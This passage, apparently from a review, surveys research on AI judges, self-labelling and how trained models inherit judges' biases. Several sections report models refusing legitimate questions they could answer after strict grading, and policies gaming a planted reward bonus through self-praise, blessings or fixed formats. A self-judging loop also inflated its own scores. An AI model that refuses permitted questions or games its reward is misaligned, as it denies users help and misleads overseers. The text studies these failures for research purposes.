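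Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *S³Gym*, tested self-judgment on a much larger scale, with seven models playing seven text-based games. Before each move, the model predicted how much reward the move would earn, and it never saw the true reward. Across 116,117 moves, accuracy in predicting whether a move would earn any reward ranged from 50 per cent in a chess puzzle to 88 per cent in a version of Plants vs. Zombies. In the chess puzzle, the models expected a reward and got none on 36.5 per cent of moves. The higher figures are weaker evidence of good judgment than they seem, because in several games most moves earn nothing and a model could do well by always predicting zero.

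After every three practice games, the models played three games under stricter rules. How accurately a model had judged its practice moves was almost unrelated to how much it improved (correlation −0.01). A model that correctly rates a move as bad may still fail to find a better one. Scores from three games are noisy enough to hide a weak relationship between accuracy and improvement, but a strong one should have been visible.

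Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on its own practice games, using its predicted rewards to choose the examples. The model's score on a game about trust rose from 0 to as high as 30, while its score on Plants vs. Zombies fell from 23 to 6 after the first update and stayed there. They ran no comparison with examples chosen by the true reward, so bad self-judgment is only one possible cause of the drop.

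### When to stop revising

A developer should let the outside score decide how many revisions to use. That takes a sample of prompts, with the first answer and every revision saved, and graders who don't know which version is which. They need one score for the fault that the revisions are supposed to fix and another for whatever they might damage, such as harmlessness and helpfulness. For each prompt, the gain from one more revision is the new version's score minus the previous version's. With n prompts and a standard deviation of s between the gains, the extra revision is worth having if

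average gain − 1.645 × s / √n > 0

which means that a gain this large would appear by chance less than about one time in twenty.

Suppose that on 200 prompts the first revision raises harmlessness by 0.30 points out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.5. This exceeds the margin of 0.17, so the revision passes. If the second adds only 0.10, it fails, and the developer should use the first revision. The loss of helpfulness also needs a limit, measured from the original answer because four small losses can add up to a large one. If the limit is 0.2 points and the first revision lowers helpfulness by 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.0, the loss could plausibly be as high as 0.17, which is still within the limit. One of these checks may pass by luck, so the chosen number of revisions is worth confirming on new prompts.

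When an outside check, such as a word list or a program's tests, can run on every answer, the rule can apply to each answer separately. A revision is kept only if it raises the outside score, and otherwise the model goes back to the best version so far. The model doesn't need to see the score. When Park and Choi told their agent only whether each change had been accepted, it ended with 110 sign-ups on average, compared with 113 when it also saw the numbers. Withholding the score also gives the model less information it could use to game the check.

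The model's own score can still serve as a warning. If it keeps rising while the outside score stays level, further revisions are probably only fitting the text to the model's preferences. Someone who followed this warning would have kept GPT-4's first translation of the sentence about the mice and sent it to a person who reads Yoruba.

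## Testing what a trained model takes over from its judge

A judge's scoring errors do no lasting damage until someone trains a model on them. Evaluators should then test whether the trained model has picked up the judge's bias and whether its bias is stronger than the judge's.

### Stock phrases and overconfident labels

Bai and colleagues report that too much reinforcement learning could make Anthropic's 2022 models overly harsh towards people who sent harmful requests. It could also lead the models to add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to such requests. When a prompt asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model firmly rejected the idea and then assured the questioner of their own worth, which the prompt hadn't asked about.

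The policy had presumably learned a phrase that raised its score on almost any hostile prompt. But Bai and colleagues did not measure how often the feedback model preferred that phrase, so it could reflect a bias in the labels or an error in how the preference model generalised from them. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory or overreactive answers seemed to help, which suggests that the labels were at least partly responsible.

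Policies trained on labels close to 0 or 1 also gave more extreme answers. Labels tended to be this confident when the judge reasoned in writing, because it usually named its choice before the program read off the probabilities. Anthropic limited these probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent, a technique called clamping. This worked better than a limit of 20 to 80 per cent, which helped only slightly. These findings are Bai and colleagues' impressions from reading answers, not measurements.

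The effect of clamping is plausible because less confident labels correspond to smaller reward gaps. A label of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of ln(0.99 / 0.01), or about 4.6, while a label of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of only about 0.4. With β = 1, the best policy would multiply the odds of the favoured answer by 99 for the first label and by 1.5 for the second.

Clamping shrinks good judgments along with bad ones, though. Suppose a judge is always nearly certain, and picks the "Certainly" answer in 55 of 100 pairs of equally good answers. Clamping its labels to 40–60 per cent cuts the reward gap from 0.20 to 0.04. If the same judge picks a clearly better answer in 90 of 100 pairs, clamping cuts the gap for those pairs from 2.2 to 0.3. Much like a higher β, clamping slows the policy's movement in every direction, but the bias stays at least as large relative to the judge's good judgment.

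### A bias planted in the judge

To see a policy pick up a bias, it helps to know exactly what the bias is. Wang and colleagues planted one by adding a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

reward = J + 0.5 × b

J is the score for how well an answer meets its rubric, and b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer within the answer, and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with each feature's bonus on a dataset of general instructions and a dataset of health questions. They counted reward hacking as starting at the step when the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

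The policy picked up the bias in six of the eight runs. The full reward kept climbing while J levelled off or fell. In the other two runs, the policy did not pick up blessings when trained on general instructions, or the fixed format when trained on health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model produced these features too rarely in those settings to receive the bonus, and that longer training might have changed the result.

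Hacking began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. Wang and colleagues link this to how often the favoured feature accompanied good answers early in training, before any hacking. They measured that with an odds ratio, the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds in an unsuccessful one. On the instructions, the favoured words had an odds ratio of 1.09 and hacking began at step 116. Self-praise had a ratio of 0.53, and hacking began only at step 478. At that ratio, a feature found in 10 per cent of failed answers would appear in about 6 per cent of successful ones. The order was the same on the health questions, although six runs are few for a general rule. A leaning seems to spread sooner if the habit it favours already accompanies good work, because the legitimate part of the reward then helps to spread it.

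Training with the self-praise bonus did damage that was easy to miss. Training on health questions without a bonus raised the model's score on HealthBench, a medical test, from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus lowered it to 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, the self-praising model from the instruction runs scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the one trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge gives higher scores for the same habits.

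This experiment shows that a policy can inherit a leaning from its judge's score. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens in practice, since few natural leanings are likely to be as large and consistent as a fixed bonus of 0.5.

### Errors about one answer and errors about a kind

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) instead studied judges' natural errors. In 814 runs, they trained two policies, or "students", Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so a student should answer only if it is more likely than not to be right.

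The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples eight attempts at each question and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four attempts at naming the capital of the Roman Empire say Rome and four say "I don't know". If the judge rejects Rome, those answers score about −1 and the abstentions about +1. If it accepts Rome, the signs reverse. If all eight attempts say Rome, the verdict makes no difference, because every attempt earns the average reward.

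The graders included the answer key, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and five open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters. The open models graded without a reference answer, giving a probability that the student was right. At a threshold of 0.5, one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70 to 80 per cent of the untrained students' answers, many of which were wrong. Its students learned to answer everything, so Yue and Vance raised the thresholds. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35 per cent of the untrained student's answers.

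A judge's errors about single answers hardly carried over to new questions. On the training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because the student had memorised what that judge would accept. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. Correct verdicts carried over just as little. A student whose grader had the right answers corrected about one more answer in a hundred than a student that graded itself.

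The judge's errors about a kind of question did spread to other questions of that kind. Among the 750 training questions in one set, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. The Llama student answered 12 of them correctly, but Qwen3.5-9B at its strictest setting rejected 11 of those 12 answers. Yue and Vance then asked the trained student about 270 former states not in the training set. Before training, Llama had named 187 of the capitals correctly, but afterwards it answered "I don't know" for 98 per cent of them. It still answered nearly all the questions about present-day states.

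Students of the strict judges could still name most of the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", these students correctly answered 95 per cent (Llama) and 90 per cent (Qwen) of the former-state questions they had declined.

Part of the loss came from strictness alone. Yue and Vance used the answer key instead of the judge, but rejected right answers at random until Llama abstained about as often as it did under the judge. Llama then declined 54 per cent of the former-state capitals, compared with 98 per cent under the judge. Only the remaining 44 points depend on which answers the judge rejected.

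Students of the strict judges also declined questions that weren't about capitals. When new questions asked which country something is in, they declined 83 per cent (Llama) and 52 per cent (Qwen) of those they had been sure of and right about. Students trained with equally strict random rejections declined 42 and 27 per cent.

#### Changing twelve verdicts by hand

These figures could still reflect some other difference between the judges. To rule that out, Yue and Vance copied one judge's rejections onto the training questions and removed the judge. They then set the verdicts on the 12 correct former-state answers by hand and left the other verdicts unchanged.

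| Copied verdicts | Correct former-state answers rejected | Capitals Llama then declined | Capitals Qwen then declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (Mistral-Nemo-12B) | 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| Strict (Mistral-Nemo-12B) | 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| Strict (Mistral-Nemo-12B) | 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| Strict (Mistral-Nemo-12B) | 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |
| Lenient (Qwen3.5-9B) | 0 of 12 | 5% | not tested |
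| Lenient (Qwen3.5-9B) | 12 of 12 | 90% | not tested |

The lenient grader accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Each strict figure averages only two runs, which could differ widely. With none of the 12 rejected, one Llama run lost 9 per cent of the capitals and the other lost 54 per cent. The lenient comparison is clearer, since the three runs with no rejections lost 0, 1 and 13 per cent, and the three with 12 rejections lost 79, 93 and 100 per cent.

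This is strong evidence of causation, because the graders in each comparison differed on at most 12 of 750 questions. It also shows that a few biased labels can affect the trained model. Twelve labels are 1.6 per cent of this training set, so an auditor who sampled 100 labels at random would expect to see one or two of them.

#### Further than the judge

At the strictest setting, the judge rejected even some answers that it rated as very likely correct. Qwen3.5-9B gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the correct capital of the Roman Republic, but the threshold was about 0.98. Before training began, the threshold had therefore turned slightly lower confidence in one kind of answer into nearly uniform rejection, much as hard labels exaggerate a slight preference.

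Training then widened some differences and removed others. At its strictest setting, OLMo-2-13B rejected 84 per cent of Llama's correct answers about unseen former states and 46 per cent of those about present-day states. The Llama students it trained declined 89 per cent of the questions about former states but only 5 per cent of those about present-day states. With a more lenient threshold, the same judge rejected 44 per cent of the answers about former states, and its students declined 7 per cent of the questions.

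Under strict judges, the Llama student seems to almost never answer the kinds of question its judge mostly rejects, while it still answers the kinds its judge mostly accepts. The Qwen student was less extreme. In seven of eight comparisons, it declined former-state capitals less often than its judge rejected them, though it still declined 31 to 58 per cent of the capitals its strict judge would have accepted. A student can therefore amplify its judge's preferences, but whether it does depends on the model, even with the same judge and recipe.

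#### What averages and juries miss

The lost category did not show up in the overall figures. On new questions, students of the strict judges withheld answers they knew 25.5 times per 100 questions, compared with 26.6 for students trained with random rejections that made them abstain equally often. The strict judges shifted these refusals from some kinds of question to others without increasing their number.

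The comparison with random rejections matters because strict judging did change the overall figures relative to the untrained model. When Qwen3.5-9B judged at its strictest, Llama came to decline 61 per cent of new questions, and its reward, recomputed from the true answers, fell from 80.7 to 69.0 out of 100. From these figures, a developer would notice that the model had become cautious, but not that it had given up a whole category. The runs with lenient hand-set verdicts are more worrying, because Llama declined only 6 to 8 per cent of all new questions whether it had kept the former-state capitals or lost nine in ten of them.

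Pooling five judges did not help. Yue and Vance accepted an answer only if at least three of the five judges did, and set the thresholds so that the jury accepted 35 per cent of answers. Qwen students trained on the jury's verdicts lost 85 per cent of the capitals, and Llama students lost 95 per cent. The jury told right answers from wrong ones better than any of its members, but its members were unsure about the same things. When any one judge rejected a right answer in the set of questions that included the capitals, at least two of three other judges also rejected it 76 to 88 per cent of the time.

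A less strict jury might do better. The researchers loosened the jury until it accepted as many wrong answers as single judges did at a middle setting. It then rejected two of the 12 former-state answers for one student and four of the 12 for the other, while the single judges rejected between four and eight. The researchers did not train any students with this looser jury.

### A student that grades itself

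The same study contains evidence that having a model grade itself can be safer than using an outside judge. Yue and Vance drew 32 answers to each question from the untrained student. If at least 20 agreed, the majority answer became the answer key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The method needs no judge, and the training itself uses no human labels.

This reward did as well as the real answer key on average across two students and three sets of questions. The difference in true reward was 0.2 points out of 100, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.1 points worse to 0.7 better. The students also kept about nine in ten of the former-state capitals. The table gives the results on the questions that included capitals.

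| Grader | True reward, Qwen | True reward, Llama | Capitals lost, Qwen | Capitals lost, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 65.3 | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Student's own vote | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, threshold 0.5 | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, strictest | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |

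In one setting, training students on their own votes was even more stable than training them with the answer key. The key for one set of questions accepted only a few short phrasings and rejected over a third of the right answers. Four of the six Qwen students trained with that key ended up answering "I don't know" to every question, while none of the 18 students trained on their own votes did.

The vote is biased by the student's own overconfidence. On one of the six combinations, the Qwen student with TriviaQA questions, it did 3.4 points worse than the answer key. Answers that only just reached 20 votes there were right less than half the time, so the reward taught the student to guess. Raising the requirement to 27 votes fixed this, but finding the right number takes some labelled questions. Requiring all 32 answers to agree was too strict, and the students lost 24 per cent (Qwen) and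 59 per cent (Llama) of the capitals because they had been less sure of those answers.

In this experiment, the model's own judgment passed on less bias than a strict outside judge of similar size, which suggests that it isn't always the worst source of labels. But the vote differs from a model that reads a constitution in two ways that probably matter. First, Yue and Vance counted the votes once, before training, so the standard couldn't change as the student learned. It did change in Shafayat and colleagues' maths training, which eventually collapsed. Second, counting works because short factual answers can match, whereas 32 replies to a request for personal advice will all be different.

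No run used the student itself as a prompted judge, so the study can't isolate what self-judging adds. The nearest case is Qwen3.5-9B grading a Qwen student. Both students lost more capitals with that judge than with any of the other three judges that Yue and Vance tested on the capitals, so the damage clearly didn't require the judge and student to come from the same model family.

The study is also limited by its use of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, very short answers and mostly one training recipe, with two to six runs for most comparisons. Smaller models showed the same kind of inheritance, but more weakly. Yue and Vance also looked for a similar pattern in open-ended requests, some harmless and some harmful. Two judges' rejections of harmless answers were not concentrated in any category, so the judges had no blind spot to pass on, and the researchers trained no models on that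 task. The study leaves open whether a constitutional judge could make a model stop answering a whole category of legitimate requests in the same way.

### Why common preference data barely moved values

On political and moral questions, the evidence points to much weaker effects, at least with standard data. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed Llama and Qwen models through training by asking them 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing, and the researchers calculated

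drift = share of a stance after training − share before

Fine-tuning on example conversations came first and moved the models' stances quickly. Llama-3-3B's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 points after fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older ChatGPT model. Later training on preference labels usually changed them much less, both with UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI, and with Anthropic's human-labelled HH-RLHF.

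Bhatia and colleagues slightly understate the later drift when they call it minimal. In their UltraFeedback results, support for action on climate change rose by up to 27 points, depending on the training method. Most of the other shifts they list were below 15 points.

The researchers attribute the small effect to the pairs. The preferred and rejected answers in these collections mostly differed in length, tone or style and took nearly the same position, so the labels carried little information about positions. To check this, the researchers had a larger model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supporting answers were always preferred, direct preference optimisation raised Llama-3-3B's support on immigration by 53 points. A variant called SimPO raised it by 15 points. PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps the model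 close to its starting point, produced no shift.

So a judge with a strong political leaning may do little harm if it never compares two answers that differ politically. But in a constitutional pipeline, a policy that samples freely on contested questions may well produce such pairs. The fine-tuning results also suggest that a leaning in the self-critique revisions could influence the trained model more than the labels that follow.

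### Leanings that leave no visible trace

In all the cases so far, a person could in principle read the answers and see what the judge favoured. But in subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that when a model instructed to love cats writes lists of numbers, a second model trained on those lists sometimes comes to prefer cats too. The 2026 paper attributes this effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

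A judge writes none of the text that the policy learns from, so it would have to pass on the trait through its choices alone. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested this. A neutral Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. A second copy of the model served as the judge and scored each continuation c by

Δs = log P(c | instruction to love cats) − log P(c | neutral instruction)

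The researchers used the highest-scoring continuation as the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected answer. After direct preference optimisation, the student chose cats more often than a control model did. When the researchers swapped the labels, it chose cats less often. The effect also appeared with lions, but was weakest with pandas. A second round of labelling and training strengthened the effect only in some cases.

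Subtracting the neutral score removes most of what determines an ordinary judge's score, which has nothing to do with cats, so the labels reflect the preference for cats more directly. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, kept the full score. Their students, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was the student's own starting model, instructed or fine-tuned to prefer a particular animal. For comparison, Kim and Choi trained a matching student under a judge that preferred a different animal.

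Kim and Choi excluded two of 48 combinations of student, judge, text and animals because the students' texts were unsuitable. They found transfer in 17 of the remaining 46 after correcting for the number of tests. The effects were tiny. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent between the matched students, and the animal that the student named often stayed the same. The transfer disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges.

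The transfer is less mysterious than its name suggests. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and in the lists of numbers, they favored larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. Most of the number preferences remained when "You love" in the instruction was changed to "You hate", so much of the effect came from simply having the animal's name in the prompt. A constitution is also text in a judge's prompt, and its vocabulary could conceivably bias verdicts in a similar way, but neither study tests that.

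These results somewhat support the worry about self-judging in particular. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from the other model family, apparently because those judges preferred different texts, which did not move the student in the same direction. However, an effect this small is easy to miss. Both studies also scored texts by their probability instead of asking for a verdict, so they are poor guides to how much an ordinary constitutional judge would pass on.

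### When a leaning passes on, grows or fades

A leaning can pass to new questions only if something in the question or the answer reveals where it applies, because the judge is no longer there. Yue and Vance put several grading errors on one scale by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on the training questions:

| Error in the grader | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
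|---|---|
| Accepts certain wrong answers chosen by an arbitrary code | 1% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Accepts wrong answers that all the judges accept | 26% |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejects right answers to visible kinds of question | 77–87% |

A student model easily picks up a judge's preference for long answers because it can write a long answer to any prompt. This evidence suggests watching a constitutional judge for biases about style and topic, such as one toward disclaimers or against medical questions.

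Whether an inherited leaning grows or fades depends partly on how one-sided the verdicts are for a given kind of question. When Yue and Vance rejected 80 per cent of the right answers to certain kinds of question, refusals of new questions of those kinds rose by 39 points, compared with only 10 points when they rejected 50 per cent. Wrong labels spread evenly over all topics may therefore do less harm than the same number concentrated in one topic.

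The last condition is how far training can move the student from the untrained model. Yue and Vance limited this with a KL penalty in most of their runs, and 8 to 17 per cent of the students' answers to new questions changed. Without the penalty, 22 to 94 per cent changed. Two Llama students trained without it and with a lenient judge answered 39 per cent of new questions correctly, down from 75 per cent before training. In another run without the penalty, a small Granite model gave the same invented sentence in reply to 590 of 718 new questions, because its judge accepted it.

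## What happens over repeated rounds of self-labelling

Most of the training experiments so far used a fixed judge. In repeated self-labelling, each trained model becomes the next judge, so a change in its judgment affects the next batch of labels.

In each round, the model writes several answers to every prompt and then scores them, following an instruction to act as a judge. For each prompt, the program pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. It then trains the model on these pairs, usually by direct preference optimisation. The trained model writes and scores the answers in the next round.

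Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three rounds of this loop on Llama 2 70B. They wanted to avoid two limits of a conventional reward model, which can learn only from human preferences and stays frozen while the policy changes. Their final model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which a GPT-4 model compares answers. They report that their model also became better at judging.

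A model's leaderboard position can't show whether the judge that labelled its training data applied the same standard in every round. It can also hide a trait that grows over the rounds if the leaderboard's own judge favours that trait too. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up from Meta and Berkeley to *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, reports that the original way of choosing preference pairs made answers longer with each round because the judge favoured long ones.

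### A judge whose scores keep rising

The follow-up study tried to fix a weakness in the loop, which trained the model to answer but not to judge. If the judge doesn't improve, the policy may soon have nothing more to learn from it, or may start exploiting its mistakes. The study therefore added a third role for the model, as a meta-judge that compares the judgments it made as a judge.

"Meta-Rewarding Language Models" started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned it on answers that people had ranked, to teach it to judge. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and scored every answer out of five 11 times, and these scores were averaged. To discourage long answers, the training data marked the shortest of the answers with scores near the top as preferred and the longest of those near the bottom as rejected.

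To train the judge, the program picked, for each prompt, the answer whose 11 scores varied most. The meta-judge compared the judgments of that answer in pairs, and the model was trained to prefer the best judgment to the worst. The researchers trained the model on judgments only in the first two rounds, and used only answers in the last two.

They also had successive versions of the judge score a fixed set of answers from the original Llama model. The average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds. Since the answers hadn't changed, the rise must have come from the judge.

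The meta-judge's choices explain most of it:

| Choice between two judgments of one answer | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the judgment with the higher score | 63.0% | 97.7% |
| Picked the judgment shown first, when scores were equal | 47.8% | 87.8% |
| Picked the judgment shown first, all pairs | 43.9% | 68.1% |

A meta-judge that almost always prefers the judgement with the higher score trains the judge to give high scores regardless of the answer's quality. The researchers showed each pair of judgements in both orders and gave less weight to wins in the favoured position, but they report that position bias still hindered further improvement in the third round.

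The answers still seemed to improve. Over the four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent. A comparison model trained without the meta-judge reached 35.5 per cent. On Arena-Hard, the model's score rose from 20.6 to 29.1 per cent and the comparison model's to 27.3 per cent, with a margin of error of about two points on each score. Language models judged all these results, so they are not direct evidence of what people would prefer.

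#### Why scores can inflate while answers improve

Preference training uses only the ranking of the answers to each prompt. If the judge added 0.6 to every score, the program would choose the same pairs and the policy would learn the same thing.

Score inflation pushes the scores of good answers closer together, because a judge with a maximum score of 5 can't add 0.6 to an answer that already has 4.8. Suppose a better answer deserves 4.3 and a worse one 3.9, and single judgments vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 11 judgments of each answer, the better one gets the higher average about 97 per cent of the time. If inflation moves the two scores to 4.75 and 4.65 and the noise stays the same, this falls to about 68 per cent. The program still records only which answer scored higher, so many more of its labels are wrong, and they count as much as the right ones.

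The researchers saw some of this. Scores often tied, and further improvement became hard to detect as more answers approached the maximum. The judge gave scores such as 4.75, although its instructions called for whole points, and this probably preserved some of the contrast that would otherwise have been lost.

The rise in average score is clear, but the evidence that the labels drifted is much weaker. On 170 pairs of answers from the original model, the judge agreed with GPT-4 56.0 per cent of the time before any training and 57.4 per cent after four rounds. The comparison model ended at 53.0 per cent. With so few pairs, each figure has a standard error of nearly four points, so these differences could be due to chance. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain didn't last. The researchers suspect that by the later rounds the model's answers had become unlike the human-written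 ones in the test.

They also tried an outside judge, Starling-RM-34B, a reward model several times larger than the policy. After one round with this judge, the policy's win rate fell from 25.5 per cent to 24.6 per cent, whereas it rose to 27.9 per cent when the model judged itself. They think the outside judge's preference for long answers may be to blame, which would mean that replacing a self-judge doesn't help if the new judge is more biased.

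### Comparing each judge with the one before

Small models can do much worse. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, ran the loop on versions of Llama 3 and Llama 2 with about seven billion parameters. Prompting such small models to act as judges lowered performance in the first round, so the researchers calculated the reward from the model's probabilities:

reward = log P(answer | current model) − log P(answer | original model)

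An answer scores well if training has already made it more likely, so the loop tends to keep going in the direction it started. The table gives Llama 3's average accuracy on five tests of science, social reasoning and maths. CREAM is the researchers' corrected version of the loop. The last column shows results from a loop that used a separate reward model and some of the tests' training answers.

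| Rounds of preference training | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM | Outside reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% | 82.1% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% | – |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% | – |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% | – |

A developer who stopped the plain loop after two rounds would have seen a small gain and no sign of the later collapse. Llama 2, a weaker model, fell from 49.4 to 40.1 per cent in two rounds, but rose to 59.4 per cent with the outside reward model.

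Both loops started from the same model, so this comparison is fairly close to the control run needed to show that self-judging does special harm. But the outside judge was also more accurate than the model judging itself. The result therefore shows how much harm inaccurate labels can do, and it would probably have been similar if an equally inaccurate outside judge had replaced the self-judge.

#### How the correction works

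Wang and colleagues blame overconfident labels. When two answers are about equally good, the judge still has to label one as better, and the model trains on that label as if it were certain. In the next round, the judge's labels contain the resulting error as well as new ones.

Their remedy is to have the previous round's model rank the same answers. Each prompt has five answers, which make ten pairs. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is

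τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / 10

and the consistency rate is C = (τ + 1) / 2, which is simply the share of pairs that both models rank the same way. If they agree on eight of the ten, τ is 0.6 and C is 0.8. The training loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, then combines the label with its reverse:

loss = C × loss(best answer preferred) + (1 − C) × loss(worst answer preferred)

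This is the same as giving the best answer a soft label of C. With C at 0.8, the best fit is a reward gap of about 1.4.

The researchers describe the method as learning mainly from pairs on which the judges agree. In their algorithm, however, C is an average over all the prompts, so it discounts every pair in a round equally instead of singling out the unreliable labels. A near-tie that the judges rank differently counts as much as an easy pair on which they agree.

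The discount used in the first round is also unclear, because the researchers give an average consistency of 0.73 in one place and 0.39 in another for what appears to be the same comparison. If training used 0.39, the soft label slightly favoured the answer that the judge had ranked worst, yet the model improved. The improvement in that round would then have come more from weakening the labels than from finding the right ones.

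#### Errors that both judges share

Comparing two judges' rankings can't reveal an error that both make. By the second round, successive CREAM models ranked 92 per cent of pairs the same way, but their accuracy on pairs with known labels was no higher than about 70 per cent.

Suppose both figures applied to the same pairs, and each judge was right on 70 per cent of them. The judges disagree on 8 per cent of the pairs and each is right on half of those, so both are right on 66 per cent of all pairs and both are wrong on 26 per cent. When they agree, they are wrong about 28 per cent of the time. Two independent judges of the same accuracy would agree on only 58 per cent of the pairs, but they would be wrong on about 16 per cent of those.

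Agreement between successive judges is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones, because each judge is a lightly retrained copy of the last. If a round of training changed nothing, C would be 1 and the method would accept every label, including all the old mistakes. Low consistency is still a useful warning. In the plain loop, successive models agreed on only 39 and then 46 per cent of pairs before the collapse, about as often as two random rankings would.

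An outside reward model can catch some of the errors that the two models share. When Wang and colleagues measured consistency against the outside reward model instead of the previous Llama 2, average accuracy after one round rose from 48.8 to 50.2 per cent. For Llama 3, the change made almost no difference.

### What the convergence proof covers

Loops can collapse like this even though *Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers a proof that they recover from a bad start. The proof concerns how confident a model becomes, and the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model itself gives that answer.

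*Why Self-Rewarding Works* measures the starting model by its condition number:

κ₀ = average over prompts of 1 / P(most likely answer)

If the top answers to three prompts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, the condition number is (2 + 2 + 100) / 3, or about 35. A high value means the model spreads its probability over many answers on at least some prompts. An update counts as a failure on a prompt if the new model gives its own top answer a probability of 0.5 or less.

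One update can fail because the training pairs come from the model's own samples. A top answer with a probability of 0.01 appears only about once in 100 samples, so a small batch of pairs contains little evidence for preferring it. On the hardest problems, the failure rate after one update is at least roughly proportional to √(κ₀ / n), where n is the number of pairs. Failure also matters when the model is used. If the top answer has a probability of 0.4 and all the other answers share a different first word, that word has a probability of 0.6, so a program that always picks the most likely next word will miss the top answer.

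Repetition helps because each successful update makes the top answer more common in the next batch. After T rounds, the share of prompts on which the top answer's probability is no higher than 1 − δ is, ignoring constants and logarithms, at most

1 / (γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence assigns to its top answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and its runner-up. The theorem assumes that both are above zero and that the model can represent the best policy for the training objective. The second term in the brackets reflects the starting model's influence and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

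However many rounds there are, repetition can at most halve the bound from its value after one round. This is because c covers the starting model and every prompt, so κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c and the second term can't be larger than the first. With n = 10,000, c = 0.01 and κ₀ at its maximum of 100, the bracketed expression is 20 after one round, 13.0 after two and 10.9 after three, and it never falls below 10. A real loop could improve by more than this, but the theorem doesn't show it.

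#### Confidence without correctness

The theorem holds whether or not the top answer is right. The ideal update is a case of sharpening, which keeps the answers in the same order of probability. Suppose a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.5 as the capital of Australia, Canberra 0.4 and everything else 0.1, treated as one answer. With β = 1, each round squares the current probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The model therefore becomes more certain of its wrong answer, with Sydney rising to 0.60, 0.71 and then 0.86 over three rounds.

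*Why Self-Rewarding Works* nevertheless presents the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. That claim holds only if the flaw is a lack of confidence. If the model's most likely answer is biased, the same process makes the bias stronger.

Majority-answer training rewards confidence in the same way. The majority vote also stops being a check on the policy once the policy can influence it. This happened in Shafayat and colleagues' maths training before the collapse, but not in Yue and Vance's experiment.

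### Retraining on text instead of labels

Collapse is better known from models that train on their own writing without preference labels. These models learn to imitate everything in that writing, including faults that no judge would have rewarded. Training on preference labels, by contrast, does not directly reinforce a fault that both answers contain.

Imitation also loses rare material by chance. If a model uses a certain turn of phrase in one of every 10,000 texts and writes 27,752 texts for its successor, there is about a 6 per cent chance that the phrase never appears. The successor then has no example to learn from and is less likely to use the phrase in the texts it writes for the next model. Researchers call the gradual loss of rare material, and of quality with it, model collapse.

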